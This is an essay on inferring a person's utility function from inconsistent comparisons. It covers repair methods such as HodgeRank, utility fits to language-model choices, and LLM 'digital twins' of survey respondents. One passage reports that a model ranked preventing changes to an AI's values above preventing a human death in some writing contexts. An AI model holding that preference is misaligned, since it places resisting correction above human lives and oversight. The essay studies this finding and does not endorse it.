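The robot's comparisons with the floor imply that the bins are 24 points apart for a cube and 18 for an egg, but it reports 20 and 17. A robot whose scale compresses large differences would give answers like these, with a bigger shortfall for the bigger difference. If that is the explanation, the robot has no conflict between its values, and the right scores are 12 for a cube and 9 for an egg. The least-squares rule treats the measurement error as a conflict between values and compromises, giving 10.46 and 8.60. Discounting inconsistent answers wouldn't help, because a robot that always compresses its scale the same way gives consistent answers.

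## Computer tests on inconsistent comparisons

Armstrong's sorting robot example had so few comparisons that a reader could combine them by hand. Other researchers have run the combining step on computers, using comparisons with random errors, gaps and cycles.

### A network that learned to sort

Kirchner, a participant in a research program called AI Safety Camp, trained a small neural network on pairwise choices in 2022. The textbook way to measure someone's utility function is to rank every outcome and then offer her gambles between the best and the worst. Kirchner thought nobody would have the patience for this, and a single wrong answer can spoil the ranking. The experiment therefore treated mistakes as noise. Each time a person considers an outcome, she perceives its true utility plus a random error, so the chance that she picks outcome G over outcome B depends on the gap between their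 utilities. Kirchner approximated that chance with the logistic function:

P(G over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(U(B) − U(G)))

Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each comparison in which the person chose G and rejected B, the network pays a penalty, or loss, of

log(1 + e^(U(B) − U(G)))

The loss is about 0.69 if the network scores the two equally and about 0.05 if it scores G three points higher. Developers use the same formula to train reward models, which learn from human judgments to score an AI system's outputs.

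When the choices were consistent, the loss was close to zero after 20,000 training steps, and the utilities rose in roughly equal steps from the worst item to the best. When Kirchner made 10% of the choices random, the network still recovered the right order. niplav's *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* cites this result as one of the few earlier attempts at the problem. When some choices formed a cycle, the network approximated the order reasonably well, but the utilities around the cycle were closer together.

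The order of the utilities is more meaningful than the gaps between them. When choices are perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the utilities move further apart, so the gaps depend on how long the network trains, not on how strong the preferences are. Only inconsistent choices give the formula information about strength. If a person often reverses her choice between two outcomes, the formula places them close together. Kirchner hoped that this would make the gambles unnecessary for outcomes that people sometimes confuse. But someone who always picks vanilla over chocolate, chocolate over mint and mint over vanilla also gets three equal scores, although she never reverses a choice.

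Commenters asked why Kirchner needed a neural network. One pointed out that a table with one number per item could represent any utility function over so few items and would be easier to train. Another suggested something like Elo, the rating system for chess players. Kirchner agreed that the network was overkill for this example but replied that it could generalize. An Elo system gives a new item a standard starting score, whereas a network can use the item's similarity to items in its training data. This matters for Armstrong's agenda, which requires scoring worlds that nobody has compared. However, Kirchner reported no test on items left out of training, so the experiment doesn't show that the network generalizes well.

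A commenter also noted that some utility function always fits best, however inconsistent the choices are, and worried about relying on it when the choices are very inconsistent. The commenter suggested that an AI might instead point out the conflicts and ask people to resolve them. Kirchner proposed checking whether the fitted function predicts choices better than a coin flip, which would at least detect the worst cases.

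### Two ways to repair a circle

The blogger niplav studied the repair itself, using graphs in which an arrow from one option to another means that a person prefers the first. The arrows don't show how strong a preference is. If two options have no arrow between them, she can't compare them, and arrows in both directions mean that she is indifferent.

One method, which we call the fewest-changes repair, returns every complete ranking without ties that requires adding or removing as few arrows as possible. The other method gives every arrow the same weight, applies HodgeRank (the least-squares method described earlier) and ranks the options by score, allowing ties.

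The ice cream circle shows the difference. HodgeRank scores vanilla, chocolate and mint equally, which gives up all three preferences. The fewest-changes repair reverses one arrow and keeps the other two preferences, but any of the three arrows will do. It therefore returns three rankings:

- vanilla, chocolate, mint
- chocolate, mint, vanilla
- mint, vanilla, chocolate

A commenter on Kirchner's experiment compared the two methods to rationality coaches. One tells you to consider the flavors equally good from now on, and the other to reverse one of your preferences. Which coach is better depends on whether you mind losing preferences more than breaking the circle arbitrarily.

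Missing comparisons cause the same problem even when no preferences are circular. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas but hasn't compared either with cherries. The fewest-changes repair returns three rankings, with cherries first, in the middle or last. niplav's implementation of HodgeRank puts cherries in the middle, as Armstrong's equal-average convention would.

To find out how often ties occur, niplav ran the fewest-changes repair on every possible graph with up to five options and on random samples of larger graphs.

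| Options | Average number of equally good repairs | Graphs with only one best repair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 4.9 | 16% |
| 5 | 9.4 | 10% |
| 6 (sample) | 18.1 | 6% |
| 7 (sample) | 36.4 | 4% |

The average nearly doubles with each added option. In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav had guessed that it was more likely to fall. One example in that draft has seven options, seven arrows, a single circle and 49 equally good repairs.

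These averages count every graph equally, so on average half the pairs in a graph have either no arrow or arrows both ways, and neither indicates which option to put first. If a person compared every pair of three options and always had a preference, the average would be only 1.5, because six of the eight possible sets of answers are consistent and the other two are circles with three repairs each. Most of the ambiguity in the table therefore comes from missing information, not from contradictions. That isn't reassuring for Armstrong's agenda, because people have compared very few pairs of possible worlds.

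A good repair should also keep whatever was already consistent. If someone has a clear ranking of fruit and a clear ranking of dairy products but contradicts herself about food in general, we would want to keep both rankings. According to niplav, HodgeRank preserved every consistent part in 87.5% of the five-option graphs, against 80.1% for the fewest-changes repair. The second figure is doubtful, because the count printed beside it works out to 23%. In the random samples with seven options, the fewest-changes repair did better, at 69.3% to 63.9%. The measure also favors HodgeRank because it counts a tie as preserving a preference, so HodgeRank fully preserves the ice cream circle even though it leaves the person with no favorite.

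No method can do well on everything here. For example, ten circles of three options can be stacked so that everything in one circle beats everything in the circles below. A largest consistent part contains one preference from each circle, so there are 3¹⁰ or 59,049 of them. A single ranking can respect only two of the three preferences in a circle, so it contains at most 2¹⁰ or 1,024 of these parts. To include every part in at least one ranking, a method would have to return at least 58 rankings for these thirty options, and that minimum grows exponentially with the number of circles.

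The methods' running times also differ greatly. HodgeRank's grows roughly with the cube of the number of options. The fewest-changes repair, like the Kemeny ranking, is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly for large sets. But niplav proved that if everything in one group beats everything in another, the fewest-changes repair never mixes the two groups. For HodgeRank this is a conjecture, which held in every graph with up to five options and in random samples with up to thirteen.

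HodgeRank's result can also depend on when we apply it. In one of niplav's examples, a person prefers land animals to air animals and air animals to water animals, then learns to classify them as mammals, birds, insects and fish. Her old preferences carry over in proportion to how the old categories split, and the resulting preferences may conflict. If her categories change twice, using HodgeRank to repair her preferences after each change can leave her with a slight preference between two options, while using it only once at the end leaves her indifferent.

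### Preferences between gambles

Both repairs work on preferences between definite outcomes, but a utility function is also supposed to guide risky choices. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

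0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million)

and the second requires the opposite. No utility function allows both.

A graph whose options are the three sums of money can't record these answers. If we make each of the four gambles an option, the graph has two separate arrows and no circle, so both repairs would leave the preferences unchanged. The contradiction appears only when we use the probabilities, which the graph leaves out. A relation over all possible gambles would include the probabilities, but there are infinitely many gambles, and niplav found no way to repair such a relation. The post ends with neither repair clearly better and no satisfactory method for gambles.

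### Utilities fitted to language models

Kirchner and niplav invented their data. The largest test on real choices uses those of language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models have coherent values by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B", usually ten times for each prompt, and the researchers averaged the results over both orders of the options.

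They then fitted a model much like Kirchner's, keeping the bell curve and giving each outcome its own amount of noise. Outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts a gap into a probability. A program chose which pairs to ask about next, favoring outcomes with similar scores and few comparisons so far. The researchers judged the fit by how well it predicted the model's choices.

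The fit improved as models got larger. The chance that three random outcomes formed a circle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for answers chosen by coin flips. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its results, which the Allais choices violate. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

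The most widely discussed result concerned exchange rates. For each kind of good, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve U(N) = a ln(N) + b to the utility of N units, then calculated how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such rates are sensitive to small differences in utility, because the logarithmic curve turns a fixed difference in utility into a multiple of the quantity. If two countries' curves have the same slope a, a difference of 2.3a between them gives a rate of ten to one.

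The answers did stay consistent under many superficial changes. For both GPT-4o and a smaller version, the utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors and different option labels, and when the question came in the middle of long software logs.

The order of the options did sometimes matter. GPT-4o answered "A" whether the car or the $3,000 came first, but it always took $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model shows indifference by always answering "A" when it has to choose. Averaging the answers across both orders turned them into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predicted choices much better.

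### The dispute over their stability

There is little doubt that the utilities fit well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure on seven newer models in four subject areas, and the fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for testing. Its title refers to a gap between these utilities and the models' behavior. Other researchers have questioned what a good fit means.

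In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) allowed a model to answer that it was neutral, and the finding that it valued lives in some countries above others failed to replicate. This fits the example of the car and the $3,000, since a forced choice can make near-indifference look like a preference. The ranking could still be meaningful, because a model with a slight leaning might answer that it is neutral. But the result is a good reason not to describe the exchange rates as trades the model is willing to make.

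In Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues' *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), five models faced the same choices between 50 outcomes, both with no stated purpose and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, especially in the categories of animals, human life and the AI's own survival. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but in none when it was writing a news article.

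The exchange rates moved more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate in any context was 2.47 times the smallest. That ratio compares the extremes of five estimates, so it exaggerates the usual difference. Between two contexts, the rate typically shifted by a factor of 1.55, which is still a lot for a rate meant to measure how many lives equal how many others. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects.

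*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested what happens when one option gradually gets better. It took statements from Mazeika and colleagues' list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. If a model's values are coherent, a better version should never win less often against the same alternative. On average, only 59.5% of the sequences passed, but the models identified the better of two versions 97.3% of the time when shown both side by side. Larger models weren't reliably more coherent. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed in 58.6% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 74.3%. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4.

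Ajayi and colleagues argue that it is easy to find a utility function that fits a fixed list of choices, and that the real test is whether the function extends to new cases. That is also the right test for Armstrong's agenda, but their pass mark is harsh. A sequence of seven versions fails if it contains a single dip, however small. GLM-4.5 Base, which lacks the usual training to follow instructions, passed in only 10.1% of cases, even though a steadily rising curve fitted its answers about as well as those of any other model. Many of the failures must therefore be small dips in a real upward trend.

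Averaging can also create a ranking that was not in the original answers. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using stories about seven moral principles at six levels of severity. Reversing the order of the options changed a model's ranking of the principles, or whether it had one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, Grok moved violations of physical care from worst to second least bad. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over both orders and all six levels, four of the five models had a clean ranking, and these four rankings were very similar and resembled what most people say. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings that went into it.

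This is a serious problem for Mazeika and colleagues' procedure, which averages in the same way. They could reply that such reversals are a sign of indifference, because a model that tends to choose whichever option comes first could produce nearly opposite rankings when the order changes. But then the averaged scores would all be close together, and tiny differences would decide the ranking. Wasson and colleagues also read each choice from the probabilities of the model's first word, before it could reason, and a model that reasons first may answer differently.

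### One ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young, who study complex systems at the University of Vermont, suspect that there is often no single ranking to find. In their paper *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), seven language models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people to sacrifice in a driverless-car dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. If a chooser has one score per item and equal noise on every item, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The models broke this rule far more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

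The rule is stricter than the model Mazeika and colleagues fit, which lets noise differ between outcomes. Unequal noise can break the rule, but it can't explain a cycle in which each option is usually chosen over the next. Chawla and colleagues found such cycles too. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

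Their alternative is that a model has several consistent rankings and uses one at random each time it answers. In the ice cream circle, if a chooser follows each of the three fewest-changes rankings a third of the time, vanilla beats chocolate in two of the three, chocolate beats mint in two, and mint beats vanilla in two. Randomly switching between the rankings that niplav's method offers as alternative repairs can therefore also produce the circle.

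A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single one, but it isn't clear that the extra rankings represent different values. The best description of OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations used the equivalent of nearly five rankings. Those questions have correct answers, so the extra rankings more likely reflect patchy knowledge. Gemma 4 31B's choices were best described by just one ranking for the driverless-car dilemma and about three for the jokes.

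These results support relying on the broad order of outcomes in Armstrong's procedure. A fitted ranking held up under random errors in Kirchner's experiment, and under rewording and changes of task in the language models, at least where the outcomes were far apart in value. The finer ranking and the sizes of the gaps are much less secure, and the gaps matter whenever a utility function is used to weigh one thing against another. HodgeRank, with its ties and averages, always returns a unique answer, but this doesn't show that the person's comparisons determine that answer.

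Armstrong expects meta-preferences to supply some of what is missing, but none of these experiments included them. Suppose the person in the ice cream example thinks her preference for mint over vanilla comes from an advertisement and wants it to count half as much. Armstrong's least-squares rule also uses each weight as the target gap, so the targets are now 1, 1 and ½. If vanilla is x points above chocolate and chocolate is x points above mint, the rule minimizes 2 × (1 − x)² + ½ × (½ + 2x)², which is lowest at x = 0.375. Vanilla now ranks first and mint last, which is one of the three repairs that were tied on the comparisons alone.

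## Predicting a person's answers to questions nobody asked

All of those tests started from a finished list of comparisons. Armstrong's agenda needs a list that nobody could collect by asking, so in *One-step hypothetical preferences* he has the AI estimate a person's reactions to a vast number of brief questions. Researchers have since tried something similar with language models and compared the predictions with people's answers.

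### Predictions from a two-hour interview

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first released as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They later repeated the simulations with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and the figures here come from those later simulations.

An AI interviewer spoke with each participant for about two hours, asking about her life story and her views on society. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. The participants also filled in questionnaires, and again two weeks later. To simulate a participant, the researchers gave a language model her transcript and told it to answer as she would. They withheld her answers to the questions they were testing, and dropped questions that overlapped substantially with the interview.

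The main test used 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

| Source of the prediction | Matches the participant's answer |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Language model, demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Language model, interview | 69.4% |
| Language model, interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

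Studies of this kind often divide the model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers. Here that gives 92%, which overstates how much the model knows about the individual, because always guessing the most common answer would score 75%. A more informative scale sets that guess at zero and the participant's own repetition rate at one. On this scale, the model scores one half with the interview alone and two thirds when it also has the survey answers.

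The interviews didn't help to predict choices about money. The participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much to share with another player. Using the interview and survey answers, the language model missed their choices by an average of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everybody missed by 0.28, and the participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them under real incentives. This matters for Armstrong's procedure because it needs the weights of a person's preferences as well as their directions, and trade-offs are the best evidence about weights.

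### Groups are easier than individuals

Park and colleagues haven't made their interviews public, but *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a similar dataset that anybody can use. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and choices. Each person spent almost two and a half hours answering. The researchers gave these answers to a language model to create a "digital twin" of each person.

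A twin's accuracy was measured by how close its answer came to the person's on the question's scale, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 counts as 83% accurate. The twins scored 71.7%, compared with 59.2% for random guessing and 81.7% for people answering the same questions again two weeks later.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share a certain article. The twins were 74.8% accurate, compared with 74.6% for a language model given only 14 demographic facts about each person and 73.4% for one given no information about them. The 500 answers added almost nothing by this measure.

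The twins did help rank people. Suppose two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their backgrounds might predict 3 for both. Their twins might predict 3 and 5, which is no closer on average but ranks them correctly. Peng and colleagues measured this with the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers to the same question. A correlation of 0 means there is no linear relationship between the two sets of answers, and 1 means there is a perfect one. The average was 0.20, compared with 0.15 using demographic facts alone.

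A twin can also predict a group's answers correctly while getting individuals' answers wrong. In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease that threatened to kill 600. When the safe plan was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result, but only 22% did when the same plan was described as 400 people dying. This is a framing effect, a change in preference caused by the wording.

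*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared people and their twins on this problem and 11 other experiments from Toubia and colleagues' dataset. The wording shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and the twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. But among people who had read the same wording, the correlation between a person's answer and her twin's was 0.003, so the twins did not predict who would lean toward the gamble.

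Wang and colleagues explain how this can happen. If we shuffled the twins' answers at random among the people who had read the same wording, the averages and the framing effect would stay the same, but all the information about individuals would be lost. A good match between averages is therefore no evidence that a twin resembles its person.

| Study | People | Questions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
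| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 | 164 outcomes in new studies | 0.20 on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 2,058 | 12 classic experiments | 0.03 (median) |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,056 | Attitudes of Democrats and Republicans to each other | 0.22 for the best of six language models |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | 500 | 183 questions from a household survey | 0.59 for the best setup |

The last row comes from *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026), which built twins from a German panel survey that has run for 41 years. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8%. The survey covers work, family and household matters, where one answer often predicts another, and this probably explains much of the difference. Armstrong's questions, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights, look more like those in Peng and colleagues' new studies. The first version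 of Park and colleagues' paper also reported much higher correlations than Peng and colleagues found, but it calculated them across questions for each person. A model can score well on that measure just by knowing which statements nearly everyone agrees with.

Better language models have helped only modestly so far. Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.23. In Wang and colleagues' test on political attitudes, newer versions came closer to the average human results in all three model families, but the correlation with individuals fell slightly in one family.

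*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models and found that those trained specifically on behavioral data reproduced the variety of people's answers better than general-purpose models, but often predicted individuals less accurately. Its experiments suggest that training on more diverse data can improve both. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) assembled experiments with 208,021 participants and found that telling a model a participant's age, education, questionnaire answers and similar facts made almost no difference to how well it predicted her responses. However, those descriptions were much less detailed than a two-hour interview.

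Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins estimated even a group's average answer only about as accurately as a survey of ten people would. When asked whether they would take a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk, about 45% of Toubia and colleagues' participants refused, but only 4% of the twins did.

A group average may be enough for market research, but Armstrong wants one person's utility function. If an AI fills the gaps in her preferences with typical answers, the result will drift toward the values of a typical person like her. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to the real person's. Park and colleagues' richest simulations did better, agreeing with the participant on 73% of the questions and with the generic model on 64%. This is the best evidence that a machine can learn something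 about an individual beyond what is typical of people like her, at least for questions about her attitudes and circumstances.

### How well people agree with themselves

People's own inconsistency limits how well anybody can predict them, but a good predictor can still do better than the person's second answer. Suppose a woman answers a yes-or-no question partly according to her mood and says yes four times out of five. Two of her answers, given independently, will match with probability

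0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68

A friend who always predicts yes will be right 80% of the time.

We can use this to estimate the highest accuracy any predictor could reach on Park and colleagues' survey. If all its questions had two possible answers and participants answered independently each time, that ceiling would be between 79.5% and about 88%. It would be 79.5% if people were completely settled on some questions and answered the rest by coin flip, and about 88% if they were equally unsteady on all of them. These limits are rough because the real survey also has questions with more than two answers, but the simulation may have more room to improve than the figure of 92% suggests.

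Toubia and colleagues' figure of 81.7% also leaves out some inconsistency, because they gave each participant the same version of every experiment both times. The framing effect appeared on both occasions, so some people would presumably have answered differently if the wording had been switched the second time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people's preferences also change with hunger, arousal, the order of questions, and whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

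A group's average answers are much steadier than an individual's. In Toubia and colleagues' data, 45.1% of participants refused the vaccine the first time and 44.8% the second, and the demand curves for 40 products were practically identical both times. Individual changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, which is one reason why groups are easier to predict.

### Contradictory answers as evidence

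Armstrong expects a person's answers to brief questions to contradict each other in informative ways, because different phrasings can bring to mind different mental models of the same issue, or different judgments within one model.

The framing results support him for groups. The wording changed people's answers in the same direction in 1981 and both times in Toubia and colleagues' study, so an AI could learn the pattern and allow for it. It is harder to say whether the pattern holds for one person. Each participant saw only one wording, so the experiment can't show which of them would have contradicted themselves, or whether a twin contradicts itself in the same places.

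To use contradictions as evidence, the AI should predict how often the woman in the example says yes, not just whether she does. An even split might mean that she barely cares, or that she cares a great deal and her answer depends on something the question left out. The AI would have to vary the question to find out which. Park and colleagues took a step toward predicting these frequencies by asking the model, for 200 participants, how likely each possible answer was.

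Simulated people currently contradict themselves too little. On gambles like those in the Allais paradox, real participants as a group chose inconsistently, but the twins all chose the safer option in both versions. Simulated attitudes are also too strongly correlated. In Park and colleagues' survey, the average correlation between answers to two different questions, ignoring sign, was 0.12 for real people, 0.36 for simulations based on demographic facts, and 0.21 for those based on interviews and surveys.

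This would distort the later steps of Armstrong's procedure. An AI that relied on simulated answers would find fewer conflicts than the person has, and a least-squares fit would leave a smaller error, so her values would seem to fit on a single scale better than they do. The simulation would already have settled some of her conflicts with whatever answers the language model was most likely to generate, without using her meta-preferences.

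### Does asking create the preference?

A different problem, raised by a reader of Armstrong's post, is that asking a question might create the preference it is supposed to measure. Somebody who has never thought about Neanderthals might answer a question about their rights more or less at random, then find reasons for the answer and stick to it to be consistent.

There is good evidence, reviewed by Kanwal and Tran, that people who have chosen between two options often come to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less. The effect is most common when their original preferences were weak or uncertain, as they are on questions people have never considered. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for a preference affects how it forms.

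Armstrong replied that later rationalization isn't really relevant, because "we're not thinking of doing all these hypothetical interventions." If nobody asks about Neanderthals, nobody becomes committed to an answer. This is a good reply to the worry about changing people, but it doesn't make the answer itself less arbitrary. If the woman would have answered at random, even an accurate prediction of her answer shouldn't count for much in her utility function. Armstrong accepts that such questions partly force people to make a choice. An AI could give little weight to answers that change with the day or with small changes in wording, though it would have to predict that variation correctly.

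The reply also assumes that the AI can predict people's answers without asking them much. So far, the best predictions have relied on a two-hour interview, hundreds of survey questions or both, which is much more than the brief, unobtrusive contact Armstrong wants. Some of the consistency that researchers observe in answers two weeks later might come from people remembering their first answers and repeating them.

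An AI could instead rely on what a person has already written. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and asked them to fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The posts didn't consistently improve the predictions compared with having no information about the person. The models did best on people near the middle of the scale, and often gave answers too close to average for people with very high or low scores. All four models, including GPT-4, are old by now, so newer ones may learn more from the same posts. Kinzinger and Hartmann's results suggest that an AI could also use answers people have already given for other purposes.

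### An answer is not a mental model

Armstrong defines a preference by the comparison a person makes in her mental model, whether or not she states it, so a predicted answer is only evidence about that comparison.

In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Park likens the simulation to a good friend or a therapist who can predict how someone will answer. A friend can do this without knowing what goes on in the person's head. Park and colleagues found that the language model sometimes found an answer in the interview transcript and sometimes inferred it using general knowledge. For instance, if a participant mentioned being in school, the model could infer that she probably had no supervisor at work. The answer appeared in the interview for about one in ten of the tested questions, and the interview gave a basis for inferring it for about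 four in ten.

Inference of this kind works for predicting survey answers but not for finding partial preferences. Suppose two people both say they would avoid an alley at night, one because of muggers and the other because of rats. A simulation could predict both answers perfectly from their age and neighborhood alone. Armstrong's procedure would need to group the first person's preference with her other fears of violence and the second's with a dislike of vermin, and the two resulting utility functions would assign different values to a clean but dangerous street.

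Even a twin that always answered as the person would, in every situation, wouldn't be enough to determine what she wants. It would give us only her policy for speech, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even her entire policy doesn't determine her preferences. To get from answers to preferences, we would still need a normative assumption, such as that people answer brief questions truthfully when they have little reason to lie. Peng and colleagues found that twins did worse when there was a socially desirable answer, and their data suggest that twins give such answers more often than people do. The predictions are therefore least reliable on the questions where people are also most likely to say something other than what they think.

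A simulation does offer one way to get closer to the mental model. An AI could ask the simulation about the alley thousands of times, changing one detail each time, such as the lighting, the smell or a police officer at the corner, and see which changes reverse the answer. Asking a real person that many times would exhaust her and probably change her mind. The results would show which variables affect the simulation's answers. But if the language model had filled the gaps in her interview with what people like her usually care about, the results would describe those people rather than her. To find out, researchers would have to ask her a few of the questions, chosen at random, and compare her answers with the predictions.

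## Asking people to settle their own conflicts

Armstrong gave his sorting robot its meta-preferences, each with a weight. A real person has to supply her own, and the agenda assumes they are definite enough to raise or lower the weights of her other preferences. If they aren't, the designers' defaults will settle most of the conflicts among her preferences.

### Ranking ten films

In *Preference synthesis illustrated*, Armstrong (2020) tried the process on himself by ranking ten *Star Wars* films. He put *The Empire Strikes Back* first and *The Phantom Menace* a distant last. He had no such order in his head beforehand. He started with a few comparisons that were clear to him, compared other films on whatever criteria seemed relevant, and then looked for circular preferences and removed them. Two pairs of adjacent films ended up tied or nearly tied, because he could rank each film against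 the rest but not against its neighbor.

He says the order would have been substantially different at another time or in another mood. The top and bottom places would probably have stayed the same, but *Rogue One* could have landed in many positions. It would have ranked higher if he had emphasized its exciting story or its depiction of the toll of war, and lower if he had emphasized the characters' emotional development.

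Armstrong found three things in the process that looked like meta-preferences. He didn't want circular preferences. Because he was going to publish the list, he preferred criteria he could defend, so although he really liked *The Rise of Skywalker*, he didn't put it above *A New Hope*. He also wanted to show that *Revenge of the Sith* was a decent film, but it lost every one-to-one comparison with films outside the prequel trilogy and finished eighth.

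He then wondered whether these were meta-preferences. The preference for defensible criteria had been partly subconscious, and the wish to defend *Revenge of the Sith* looked more like an ordinary preference. He concluded that if the category isn't clear, that part of the agenda needs improving.

The agenda's rules would allow the dislike of circles, because it is a view about the synthesis, but forbid the wish to see one film come out higher, because it is an attempt to dictate the output. The preference for defensible criteria is the hardest to classify because it depended on having an audience. If Armstrong had made the list for himself, he might have ranked *The Rise of Skywalker* higher, and the agenda doesn't determine which list is more truly his.

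The commenter Gordon Seidoh Worley had a more basic doubt. Worley thought that preferences exist only momentarily, at particular decisions, and that we may be able to say little about them beyond some statistical regularities. Armstrong asked how Worley would classify "I want to be a more generous person" or "I want to want to write". Worley called them statistical regularities over statistical regularities over preferences.

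A regularity could be enough for the agenda if it fixed a direction and a rough weight. So the disagreement is mostly about how much regularity people show, and one man's list of films is too little evidence to settle that.

### Choosing rules and breaking them

Of Armstrong's three candidates, the dislike of circles seems the most widely shared. In *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, including Armstrong, note that people often resolve conflicts between their values inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, their company and how the issue is framed. But people also seem to want their ethics to be consistent, and the paper suggests treating this desire as a third-order preference.

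When the statistician Leonard Savage first saw the gambles in the Allais paradox, he chose as most people do. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that he then realized he had violated his own sure-thing principle and changed his choice.

The principle is to ignore whatever two gambles have in common. The gambles in each Allais pair share an 89% chance of the same result. Once we ignore that shared chance, both pairs offer the same choice, so Savage considered his original answer an error.

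In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) tested whether other people react the same way. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each participant first saw 18 rules, illustrated with colored circles that stood for unspecified gambles paying up to $30. Six rules were standard axioms of decision theory, six prescribed the opposite, and six were meaningless. For each rule, participants decided whether to let the experimenters use it to choose for them or to choose for themselves. The opposite rules were controls, since someone who accepted rules only to please the experimenters or save effort would accept those too.

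She then made 33 choices between gambles, many from earlier studies in which people had violated the axioms. Finally, she saw each conflict between a rule she had accepted and her choices. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or change nothing. Any of these decisions could determine what she was paid.

| Rule | Accepted it | Accepted its opposite | Conflicts in which people changed their gambles to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
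|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 12% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C (transitivity) | 83% | 11% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Make the same choice every time | 85% | 5% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Take the gamble with better chances at every prize level (dominance) | 90% | 9% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| If you pick A over B, still do so after mixing each with the same third gamble (independence) | 83% | 14% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
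| Ignore a part that both gambles share (branch independence) | 82% | 15% | 55% | 0% | 41% |

Accepting a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. Participants broke the rules they had accepted in 30% of cases and the rules they had declined in 24%, a difference that isn't statistically significant. This result doesn't undermine Armstrong's agenda, which exists partly because people like the smoker don't act on their meta-preferences. The agenda depends more on what people do when they see that their choices conflict with a rule they accepted.

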